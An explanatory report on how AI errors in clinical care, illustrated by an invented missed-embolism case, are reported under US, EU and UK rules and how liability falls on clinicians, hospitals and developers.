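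The deadline can start before the safety team knows about the incident. Under eCFR's *Medical Device Reporting*, a hospital has "become aware" once medical personnel it employs, or who are formally affiliated with it, have the relevant information. A radiologist who compares the two scans and sees the missed clot may start the ten days then, so a committee that meets once a month would often miss the deadline.

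Within 30 calendar days, manufacturers must report to the FDA any death, serious injury, or malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They have five work days if the event requires urgent action to protect public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports.

Hospitals may report malfunctions voluntarily but do not have to, so the invented hospital has no duty to report its 50 near misses a year. If it tells the manufacturer about them, the manufacturer has to decide whether they are malfunctions. The manufacturer can argue that a tool with 90% sensitivity is working as intended when it misses one clot in ten. That argument is reasonable for any single miss, but it would be a poor one if the tool's sensitivity had fallen to 80%. The manufacturer may not discover such a fall unless hospitals tell it about the near misses.

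Hospitals do not always report incidents, even when the law requires it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had recorded 94 harm events in their own systems. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these, but they had reported five.

### Voluntary channels in the United States

Patient safety organisations collect and analyse reports from many hospitals. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, the material a hospital prepares for one of these organisations, such as its analysis of what went wrong, is generally privileged, so lawyers cannot demand it or use it as evidence in most proceedings. The privilege does not cover original records, so the woman's lawyers can still obtain her scans, her medical notes and the tool's stored output. The Act also does not excuse a hospital from making reports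 that other laws require, so the hospital should keep the facts it needs for a device report separate from the privileged analysis.

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) advises hospitals to record AI incidents in their existing safety systems and send details, with patients' identities removed, to a patient safety organisation or another independent body, which can then share the lessons without naming the hospital. The guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and CHAI, a coalition of health and technology organisations. It is voluntary, and it presents voluntary reporting as a way to avoid regulation that might hold back innovation. However, voluntary reports come mostly from hospitals that already look for problems, so they are better for discovering new types of fault than for estimating how common a fault is.

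ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has taken reports about medical technology since 1972. In August 2026, it added a route for reporting AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI describes the service as free and confidential. Its clinicians and engineers investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard. ECRI also runs a patient safety organisation with another institute. Reports to the public network may not have the same legal privilege as reports to that organisation, so a hospital should check before sending its internal analysis.

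### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the EU, Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation puts the main reporting duty on the manufacturer, which must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in a patient's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. An incident can be serious if it might have led to death or serious harm, so the rule can include near misses. National laws determine what hospitals must report.

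Under Article 88, a manufacturer must also tell the authorities about a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could change the balance of the device's benefits and risks. Trend reporting suits AI better than a rule about single events, since a fall in the embolism tool's sensitivity would appear as a rise in missed clots. But the manufacturer needs the hospitals' figures to detect that rise.

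Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires developers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. But for AI medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, because the device rules already deal with injuries. If the embolism tool missed more clots in one ethnic group, for example, the developer might have to consider both sets of rules. The AI Act's high-risk requirements are due to apply to medical devices from August 2028.

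Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to meet similar deadlines when reporting incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Clinicians and patients can voluntarily report suspected device problems through the agency's Yellow Card scheme.

| Channel | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device report | Hospital to FDA and manufacturer | Suspected device-related death | 10 work days |
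| US device report | Hospital to manufacturer | Suspected device-related serious injury | 10 work days |
| US device report | Manufacturer to FDA | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if urgent |
| Patient safety organisation | US hospital, voluntarily | Any safety event or near miss | None |
| ECRI's network | Clinician or hospital, voluntarily | Any suspected AI error | None |
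| EU device vigilance | Manufacturer to national authority | Serious incident | 15 days, with limits of 10 or 2 for the gravest |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices | Developer to national authority | Serious incident involving fundamental rights | Usually 15 days |
| British device vigilance | Manufacturer to the UK regulator | Serious incident | 15 days, with limits of 10 or 2 for the gravest |
| Yellow Card | UK clinician or patient, voluntarily | Suspected problem with a device | None |

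### When the tool is not a device

Suppose the guideline assistant at the invented hospital recommends the wrong dose of a blood thinner and a patient bleeds to death. If the assistant is exempt from US device regulation, neither the hospital nor the developer has to send the FDA a device report about the death. In the EU, the same assistant would probably be a device, and its manufacturer would have ten days to report the death.

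A state may still require the hospital to report the death, but the state's form may have no question about software. The hospital can also report to a patient safety organisation or ECRI's network, whether or not the software is regulated as a device. It can tell the developer too, but the device rules do not require the developer of an exempt tool to investigate or to warn other hospitals. The hospital therefore needs a contract that requires the developer to do both.

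Before treating the tool as exempt, the hospital should check that the exemption was valid. If clinicians couldn't have caught the error from the information on screen, the tool may fail the fourth criterion and so may always have been a device.

Staff may also have used a chatbot that the hospital never approved. Mui and colleagues recommend reviewing such an incident as a governance failure as well as a wrong answer, because nobody had tested the chatbot locally or arranged to keep its output. The hospital will learn about such cases only if clinicians can report them without being punished for using the chatbot.

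### What the FDA's reports reveal

Reports about AI devices have gone into MAUDE, the same public FDA database that holds reports about hip implants and infusion pumps. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out to assess the reports on about 950 AI devices. Their final dataset linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

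Two types of product accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One identifies microbes in laboratory samples and the other measures blood sugar through a phone app. Software that triages radiology scans, the category that includes embolism tools, had two reports in the whole period. It very probably went wrong more often than that. For comparison, the invented embolism tool misses 100 clots a year at a single hospital. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found similar gaps in reporting, with 489 reports for 36 devices and none for the other 655.

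The reports that exist often lack basic facts. Babic and colleagues compared them with reports about medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI device reports | Device reports in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

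The rules allow some of these gaps. eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit* requires a hospital to give the listed details only "if reasonably known", so a hospital that never recorded a detail can leave it out.

The categories are also unreliable. Two reports in the dataset described deaths, but neither description linked the death to the device. In another case, software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries gave a negative result for a patient who later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, then found that the software had worked and one of its analysts had made the mistake. The company was right to report the case, since a wrong result from its product had harmed the patient, but anyone counting injuries would have attributed this one to the algorithm.

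Even a careful reader of an incident report may be unable to tell whether the AI caused the incident. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a study of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, 16% of which described harm. They conclude that such reports rarely separate the AI from the hardware, the transfer of data, the workflow and the user. The reports also don't show how often people used each device, so ten reported misses look the same in the database whether the hospital performs 2,000 scans a year or 10,000, though they would be much more worrying at the smaller number.

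Babic and colleagues argue that better forms would solve only part of the problem, because many AI faults are visible only across a group of patients. If a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease and only 30 have it, the model is badly wrong, but no single prediction is enough to show this. They suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on significant changes to a device's training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use it. These updates would add useful context to the reports, though manufacturers can describe only the changes they know about.

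Other countries' databases are no easier to use. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 20 of them as of May 2025. Most had no label for AI devices, so researchers had to start from products they already knew. The UK's public register did not name the devices, and the EU's shared database had no working section for incidents.

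The FDA has been replacing its reporting system with a single platform for all the products it regulates. It launched the platform in March 2026 and planned to move device reports there by the end of May. The new platform publishes reports as they arrive instead of quarterly. This will help people spot clusters of similar faults, but the reports will still lack any facts that nobody recorded.

ECRI asked 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. Thirty-one per cent had, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small, and too far removed from daily use of the tools, to show how often AI makes mistakes. The most useful result is that about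 a third of respondents could not tell whether they had seen one.

### Fear of blame and of lawsuits

Hospitals and manufacturers can be nervous about public incident reports. The law firm Reed Smith warns in *FDA AEMS what the real time adverse event dashboard means for litigators* that the FDA's new platform will also be useful to experts who testify for injured patients. A radiologist may worry more about her manager's reaction, or about a colleague reading that she missed a clot.

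For US hospitals, some of the legal fear is misplaced. Under the device-reporting rules, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the hospital's staff caused the harm. Federal law also generally bars the use of a hospital's device report as evidence in a private lawsuit, unless whoever made the report knew it was false. Manufacturers' reports do not have that protection, so manufacturers have more reason to worry about the new platform. Hospital staff are unlikely to have read these rules, so hospitals could usefully explain them.

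Fear of blame inside the hospital needs a different remedy. Mui and colleagues want reviews to be "blame-free but not accountability-free", meaning that nobody is punished for an honest mistake but a named person has to correct its cause. Staff will judge that promise by how the hospital treats the first radiologist who reports her own miss, especially if it had been pressing her to read faster.

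Joyce and colleagues ask policymakers to consider safe harbours, which are laws that protect people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Protecting people from liability for sharing a report seems easy to justify, but protecting them from liability for the error itself would be a much larger step, because it could leave an injured patient without compensation in exchange for information that mainly benefits other patients.

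Confidentiality also has drawbacks for patients. The woman can't ask the right questions about her care if nobody tells her that software checked her scan. Australia and Canada have national guidance on telling patients openly about harm, which *Adverse event reporting in healthcare* presents as a model. In Canada, a hospital can reimburse some of a patient's expenses without admitting legal liability. A hospital that follows this approach can still keep its internal analysis privileged, as long as it tells the patient the facts.

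Legal protection would not produce all the missing reports. In the inspector general's study, the most common explanation for an unrecorded event was that staff didn't think of it as harm, and another 18% of unrecorded events were of a kind the hospital did not normally record. Immunity would not lead staff to report incidents they don't recognise. For omission errors in particular, automatic searches and stored outputs would probably uncover more incidents than immunity would.

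### A completed report

The hospital's report on the 54-year-old woman might look like this. The hospital and all the details are invented. The hospital showed the tool's output from the start, so there is no reading made without it, and the reviewers can say only that the tool may have contributed.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Event | Missed embolism on an unflagged CT scan |
| How it came to light | On 14 September 2026, a radiologist reading a second scan looked back at the first and saw the clot |
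| Patient and setting | Woman of 54 in the emergency department, short of breath, with a swollen calf; the scan request mentioned only the breathlessness |
| Tool | Embolism tool, version 3.2, alert threshold 0.50; same version and threshold as in local validation |
| User | Radiologist on the evening shift, with 14 scans waiting |
| Input | Contrast CT scan of 8 September; the log shows that the tool received every image |
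| Output | Grey indicator, score 0.44, on screen before the radiologist opened the scan |
| Expected safe output | A flag on the clot in a small outer branch of the right lung |
| Reading before the output | None recorded |
| Final reading | No embolism |
| Action taken | Emergency doctor diagnosed a chest infection and sent the patient home with antibiotics and no blood thinner |
| Outcome | Patient returned after six days with large clots in both lungs, spent two days in intensive care and recovered |
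| Severity | Serious injury |
| Rerun | Same version, same images: score 0.44, no flag |
| Reading by others | Six of ten radiologists found the clot without the tool, in a set of 40 scans |
| Trigger | Clot in a small outer branch, a known weakness of the tool |
| Mechanism | Missed detection by the tool; possibly a shorter search by the radiologist; no mention of the swollen calf in the request |
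| Effect on care | Negative report, wrong diagnosis and six days without treatment |
| Tool's contribution | Possible; the radiologist might have missed the clot without the tool |
| Patient informed | 15 September, including the use of AI software |
| Required report | Sent to the manufacturer on 24 September (due 28 September); no separate FDA report needed, because the patient survived and the manufacturer is known |
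| Voluntary reports | Analysis to the patient safety organisation; description of the fault to ECRI |
| Correction 1 | Add leg swelling to the scan request form: head of emergency medicine, by 16 October |
| Correction 2 | Start second readings of scans that score just below the threshold: head of radiology, by 30 October |
| Correction 3 | Search the past year for similar misses and contact the patients: tool's clinical owner, by 30 October |
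| Follow-up | Safety committee to compare missed clots before and after the changes: 30 April 2027 |

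## Who is liable when a clinician relies on wrong advice

The 54-year-old woman in the invented report spent two days in intensive care after the embolism tool and a radiologist both missed her clot. In the United States, she could sue the radiologist, the emergency doctor, the hospital and the developer. State law governs most of these claims, and she would need to prove something different against each defendant.

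### The clinician

A malpractice claim requires duty, breach, causation and damages (Chambers, *Healthcare AI 2026*, 2026). The clinician must have owed the patient proper care, fallen below the standard of care and so caused an injury. That standard is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. In the US, a jury usually decides whether the clinician met it, after hearing expert witnesses hired by each side.

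Nobody would dispute the radiologist's duty to the woman or the woman's injury, but breach is harder to prove. Four of the ten radiologists who later read the scan without the tool also missed the clot, so missing it was not necessarily careless. The woman's lawyers would have a stronger argument if they focused on how the radiologist read the scan. If the workstation's log showed that the radiologist closed the scan after 40 seconds, when colleagues usually take several minutes, an expert could call that careless however hard the clot was to see.

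The grey indicator would be a weak excuse for the radiologist. Under the hospital's statement of intended use, a radiologist reads every scan whether or not the tool flags it, so she was misusing the tool if she cut her search short because of the indicator. The emergency doctor relied on a signed radiology report, which is normally reasonable, but also left the woman's swollen calf out of the scan request, and a claim about that omission would not involve AI.

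According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, clinicians are not yet negligent if they work without AI, because using it is not yet customary. That could change for tasks where nearly every competent clinician comes to use it.

### The hospital

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. The main obstacle to holding a hospital liable this way is that many US radiologists work for independent groups. Many states still allow the claim if the patient reasonably believed that the radiologist worked for the hospital. But if the radiologist met the standard of care, the hospital is not vicariously liable.

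The woman could also argue that the hospital itself was negligent. Chambers lists the selection, implementation, training and oversight of AI as sources of liability for institutions. She might claim that the hospital bought the tool without testing it, ignored a fall in its sensitivity or gave radiologists too little time to read scans. But courts have said little about what a careful hospital does with AI. An expert witness could cite guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI, but hospitals have no legal duty to follow it.

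The hospital's safety records could help either side. The invented hospital's validation results show that 60 of the tool's 100 yearly misses are in small outer branches. These results are evidence of care if the hospital told its radiologists about them, but otherwise they prove that it knew of the weakness and did nothing. A hospital that never tested the tool would have no such results to be used against it, but would struggle to show that it had chosen the tool carefully.

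### The developer

According to *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, the developer may be liable for negligence if, for example, it failed to validate the model on suitable data. It may also be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for harm from a defective product. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning.

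Manufacturing defects are rare in software because every copy is normally the same. To prove a design defect, the patient must show in many states that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The missed clot alone wouldn't prove this, since the tool misses one in ten clots when it works as intended. But her scan scored 0.44 against an alert threshold of 0.50, so she could argue that a safer design would have marked it amber. The developer could reply that an amber indicator would make radiologists less careful with grey scans.

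Even with a good argument about the design, she would face three legal obstacles:

- **Software as a product.** US courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical goods, and have often treated software as a service or as information. This is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. Ordinary negligence claims do not depend on whether software is a product.
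- **The learned intermediary doctrine.** The maker of a drug or medical device usually has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor is expected to weigh the risks. If the developer clearly disclosed that the tool is weak in small outer branches, a claim that it failed to warn would probably fail. The claim would be stronger if the warning was buried in a manual that radiologists never received.
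- **Federal pre-emption.** Federal law overrides state requirements for medical devices that differ from federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this blocks most state claims over devices with premarket approval. It had ruled in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that devices cleared as substantially equivalent to older ones generally do not get this protection. Most imaging AI takes the second route, so the embolism tool's developer probably could not use this defence.

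Software exempt from device regulation cannot have this protection either, because no federal device requirements apply that could override state law. A developer that avoids FDA review therefore gives up a defence that makers of the most closely reviewed devices have.

### Following and rejecting advice

Whether a clinician was negligent depends on the care she gave, and only indirectly on whether the AI was right. In this table, "right" means that following the advice would have avoided harm, and "wrong" means that rejecting it would have:

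| AI's advice | Clinician's response | Standard of care | Likely result under ordinary negligence law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | Met or not met | No injury, so no claim |
| Wrong | Rejects | Met or not met | No injury, so no claim |
| Right | Rejects | Met | Injury, but the clinician was not negligent |
| Right | Rejects | Not met | Clinician is liable |
| Wrong | Follows | Met | Injury, but the clinician was not negligent; the patient may have a claim against the hospital or developer |
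| Wrong | Follows | Not met | Clinician is liable, and the hospital or developer may be too |

The woman's case falls in one of the last two rows, depending on how carefully the radiologist searched. Liability also requires the woman to prove causation, which is difficult here.

In practice, giving standard care can include considering the AI's advice, although the table suggests that a clinician can ignore it. A competent radiologist would consider a correct flag with a heat map, so rejecting one without a second look may be negligent. It may also be negligent to accept a flag that the images plainly contradict.

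### What *Sampson v. HeartWise* decided

The Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) is one of the few appeal decisions about medical software and a missed diagnosis. In August 2015, Josh Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to find out whether he had inherited the congenital heart defect that killed his father. The clinic used a screening programme from HeartWise.

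Clinic staff ran the programme's tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal. The report listed the ultrasound of his left ventricle and his electrocardiogram, which the clinic had interpreted, as normal. A nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill of health, according to his mother. He died 17 days later of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

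His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued the two doctors who owned the clinic, the clinic itself and HeartWise. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. The opinion, which FindLaw publishes in full, upheld part of that judgment and reversed the rest:

| Claim | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the doctors and clinic | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss it |
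| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | There was evidence that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Fraud by the clinic | Dismissed | He saw its sign and brochures only after arriving for his appointment |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Dismissed | Interpreting the results and diagnosing him were the doctors' responsibility |

The court did not find anyone liable. It revived the negligence claim against the doctors on procedural grounds and did not decide whether they had been careless. On fraud, it did not decide whether HeartWise's advertising was false or had caused the death.

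Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* presents the case as an example of how contracts can protect a developer, because HeartWise's licence left final decisions about patients to the clinic. The way Alicia Sampson argued her case also mattered. The court said HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software, but Sampson had not alleged a failure in either, or that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently. Her own expert cardiologist said the programme was built for people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29.

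The decision therefore gives the embolism tool's developer less protection than it first seems to. A patient with a supporting expert could still argue that the developer had set the threshold badly, because the court left that argument open. The case also did not involve strict product liability.

Courts have since dealt with related questions. Chambers describes a case in which a federal court let policyholders pursue contract claims against an insurer that used an algorithm in coverage decisions, because its policies had promised that clinical staff would decide. The court later ordered broad disclosure about the algorithm. A hospital that promises patients a radiologist will read every scan should make sure one does. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit that applies product liability to ChatGPT. A San Francisco court has consolidated it with similar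 suits. Neither case concerns a clinician who followed a diagnostic tool's wrong advice.

### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

Because there are so few rulings, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each participant read about a doctor treating a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system advised either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

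Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults. A doctor who rejected one dose gave the other, so the results can be arranged by the treatment the patient received:

| Treatment given | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 |
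| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| High dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| High dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, the doctor lost 1.22 points for going against the AI, whichever dose the patient received, compared with 0.42 points in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI in those three years, but the two groups of participants may also have differed in other ways.

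In both experiments, doctors who followed bad advice got higher ratings than doctors who gave the same treatment after rejecting good advice. Tobia and colleagues conclude that rejecting unusual advice and giving standard care does not make a doctor safer from liability.

Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 doctors at four German academic hospitals, because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide cases. When the AI advised the standard dose, they rated accepting the advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. Medical training evidently did not remove the preference for following the AI.

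In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 members of the public judged two lawsuits involving radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

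In the brain-bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. The last figure was 78.7% in the chest case, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 23 November 2026), which reported the 2025 results.

Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rates. When the AI had missed the bleed and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Local validation results could therefore help a radiologist defend herself, if the judge allowed them as evidence. At the invented hospital, one flag in three is false, and jurors who knew this might better understand why a radiologist rejected one.

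A later study by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the order of reading matters. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% when the radiologist had read the scan alone first and then again with the AI's result.

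These experiments are more useful for showing what sways jurors than for predicting verdicts. Participants read a short description on their own and did not deliberate or hear opposing experts. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although lawyers negotiate settlements with the likely verdict in mind.

### Pressure to agree with the tool

A radiologist who has heard about these results has a reason to accept flags she doubts. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the cost of disagreeing with AI was "too high". Bettelheim reports that Bernstein worries doctors will order unnecessary scans and examinations to protect themselves.

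Radiologists at the invented hospital reject about 450 false flags and 20 correct ones a year, assuming that they recognise every false one. If they accepted every flag for fear of being sued, they would diagnose 20 more emboli a year but also tell about 450 patients without a clot that they had one, which is more than 22 false diagnoses for each extra correct one.

Clinicians face much less legal pressure to question a grey indicator. In the brain-bleed case, participants were slightly more lenient when the AI had also missed the bleed than when there was no AI, but the six-point gap could be due to chance. A radiologist who misses a clot on an unflagged scan can truthfully say that the software found nothing either.

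Having the radiologist read each scan before seeing the AI's output might reduce the pressure. But it made little difference in Pesapane's experiment, so it may help her in court more than it helps the patient. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI has missed the problem.

Jurors may also blame physicians because physicians seem to be in control, which would make them what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

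### Did the tool cause the miss?

Suppose the woman argues that she would have been diagnosed if the hospital had not used the embolism tool. Of the 100 emboli that the tool leaves unflagged each year, clinicians miss 50 with it and would miss 30 without it, so the chance that it caused any one miss is:

(50 − 30) ÷ 50 = 40%

In a civil case, the patient normally has to show that something more likely than not caused her injury, which means a chance above 50%. If these statistics were the only evidence, all 50 patients would fail this test, even though 20 of them would have been diagnosed without the tool.

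The opposite injustice could occur if clinicians using the tool missed 65 of the 100 emboli. The chance that the tool caused any given miss would then be 54%, and all 65 patients could win, including the 30 whose emboli clinicians would have missed without it. The chance exceeds 50% only if the tool more than doubles the number of misses, here to more than 60.

The 40% depends on several assumptions:

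- **A grey indicator never helps.** If grey indicators saved time that radiologists used to find five clots they would otherwise have missed, the tool must have caused 25 misses to produce a net loss of 20. The chance would then be 50%, so 40% is a minimum.
- **The hospital's figures are accurate.** The seeded-error test described earlier would put the fall in clots found at between 6 and 34 percentage points. If clinicians find 70% without the tool, the chance could be anywhere from 17% to 53%, which includes values on both sides of the legal threshold.
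- **Nothing is known about the individual case.** Evidence about the patient's scan or the radiologist's behaviour could raise or lower the figure.
- **Treatment would have prevented the injury.** On the death rates given earlier (more than 30% without treatment, fewer than 10% with it), treatment would have made the difference about two times in three for a patient who died. If that is independent of whether the tool caused the miss, the chance that the tool caused the death is only about 27%.

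The woman's case has some individual evidence, because six of ten radiologists found her clot without the tool. The chance that the tool caused the miss also depends on how many would have found the clot with the grey indicator on the screen, so it isn't simply 60%. Suppose another ten radiologists read the scan with the indicator and three found the clot. Seven in ten would have missed it with the tool and four in ten without, so the chance would be (7 − 4) ÷ 7, or 43%. It would exceed 50% only if no more than one of the second ten found the clot. Ten readers are also too few for a reliable answer.

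The best evidence would be a reading the radiologist recorded before the tool's output appeared. But if it showed that she had found the clot and then changed her answer, it would also damage her defence.

The 40% who missed the clot matter for claims about the tool itself, whether against the developer or against the hospital for using it. In the claim against the radiologist, the patient has to show that a careful search would probably have found the clot, and she can cite the six of ten who found it as evidence. An injury can have more than one legal cause, so the radiologist and the developer could both be liable.

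Another 20 patients a year have emboli that the tool flags correctly but the radiologist rejects. They have the simplest argument about causation, because accepting the flag would have led to the diagnosis:

| Missed emboli (invented hospital, one year) | Patients | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged; clinicians would have found the clot without the tool | 20 | The tool, but nobody can tell which 20 patients these are |
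| Not flagged; clinicians would have missed the clot anyway | 30 | Not the tool |
| Flagged correctly; radiologist rejected the flag | 20 | The rejection, which is on record |

The tool's failures to flag disease and radiologists' rejections of correct flags each account for 20 missed diagnoses, but patients can prove only the rejections from the hospital's records. This adds to the pressure on radiologists to agree with flags, and gives developers little financial reason to reduce the number of cases the tool fails to flag.

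Some US states let patients claim for a lost chance of recovery even when that chance was below 50%. If courts applied that rule here, each of the 50 patients could receive 40% of full compensation, for a total equal to full compensation for 20 people. But courts developed the rule for patients whose late diagnosis reduced their chance of survival, and it is unclear whether they would extend it to uncertainty about what influenced a radiologist.

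### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has removed some of these obstacles for claims against developers. Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, which still applies to older products.

The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. Patients have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

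A single missed clot would not show that the embolism tool was defective, because nobody is entitled to expect it to find every clot. A patient would have a better case if the tool's sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80% under a common scanning protocol and the developer had neither fixed the problem nor warned hospitals.

Developers remain liable for defects that appear after the sale if the cause is a software update within their control or the lack of an update needed for safety. They are not liable if the hospital fails to install a safety update they supplied. A hospital that locks the model needs to record why it declined an update, because its decision may give the developer a defence. If the hospital substantially modifies the software without the developer's involvement, it may take on the manufacturer's liability.

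A patient who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. For the embolism tool, that evidence might include test results for small outer branches and complaints from other hospitals. The court can limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

The directive also requires courts to presume some of what the patient would otherwise have to prove:

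| What happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose the evidence that the court ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective |
| The patient has proved a defect, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
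| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Developers can rebut all of these presumptions. The presumption for typical harm could help the woman most, if she can prove a defect. An untreated clot is the typical result of software that fails to detect clots, so the developer would have to show that the radiologist would have missed hers anyway. The chance of that at the invented hospital is 60%, and national courts will have to decide whether such a statistic rebuts the presumption. The presumption for complex cases is less certain to help, because a 40% chance that the radiologist would have found the clot may not count as "likely".

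A developer also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error. If a defect and a radiologist's mistake together caused the injury, the patient can claim the full amount from the developer, which may then seek a contribution from others under national law. In *Sampson*, by contrast, the doctors' responsibility for interpreting the results helped defeat the negligence claim against the software company. Developers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence.

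The directive does not cover negligence by hospitals or clinicians. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help patients with fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, required them to presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against hospitals and clinicians therefore still depend on national law, and a patient may find it easier to sue the developer than the hospital that misused its product.

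### England

English courts use the Bolam test, under which a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. The later Bolitho case added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (July 2026) reports that the Taskforce expects courts to apply these tests to AI. A clinician who does not understand a tool well enough, or does not check its output, risks a finding of negligence. A radiologist who refuses without a logical reason to use an effective tool may also be found negligent.

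*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that clinicians currently have no general duty to follow AI advice, even from a tool that is more accurate on average. They might have to justify rejecting the advice if a national body had endorsed the tool and they could interpret its output. Accepting an output that contradicts the clinical signs could be negligent.

Patients are far more likely to sue the NHS organisation that treated them than the AI tool's developer, according to *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England. An NHS trust has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, so it stays responsible even when it relies on others to provide care. The law firm Clyde & Co says a trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI tool was defective.

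*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution had received its first claims identifying AI as a possible factor. NHS Resolution's guidance says the courts have not yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians who use AI.

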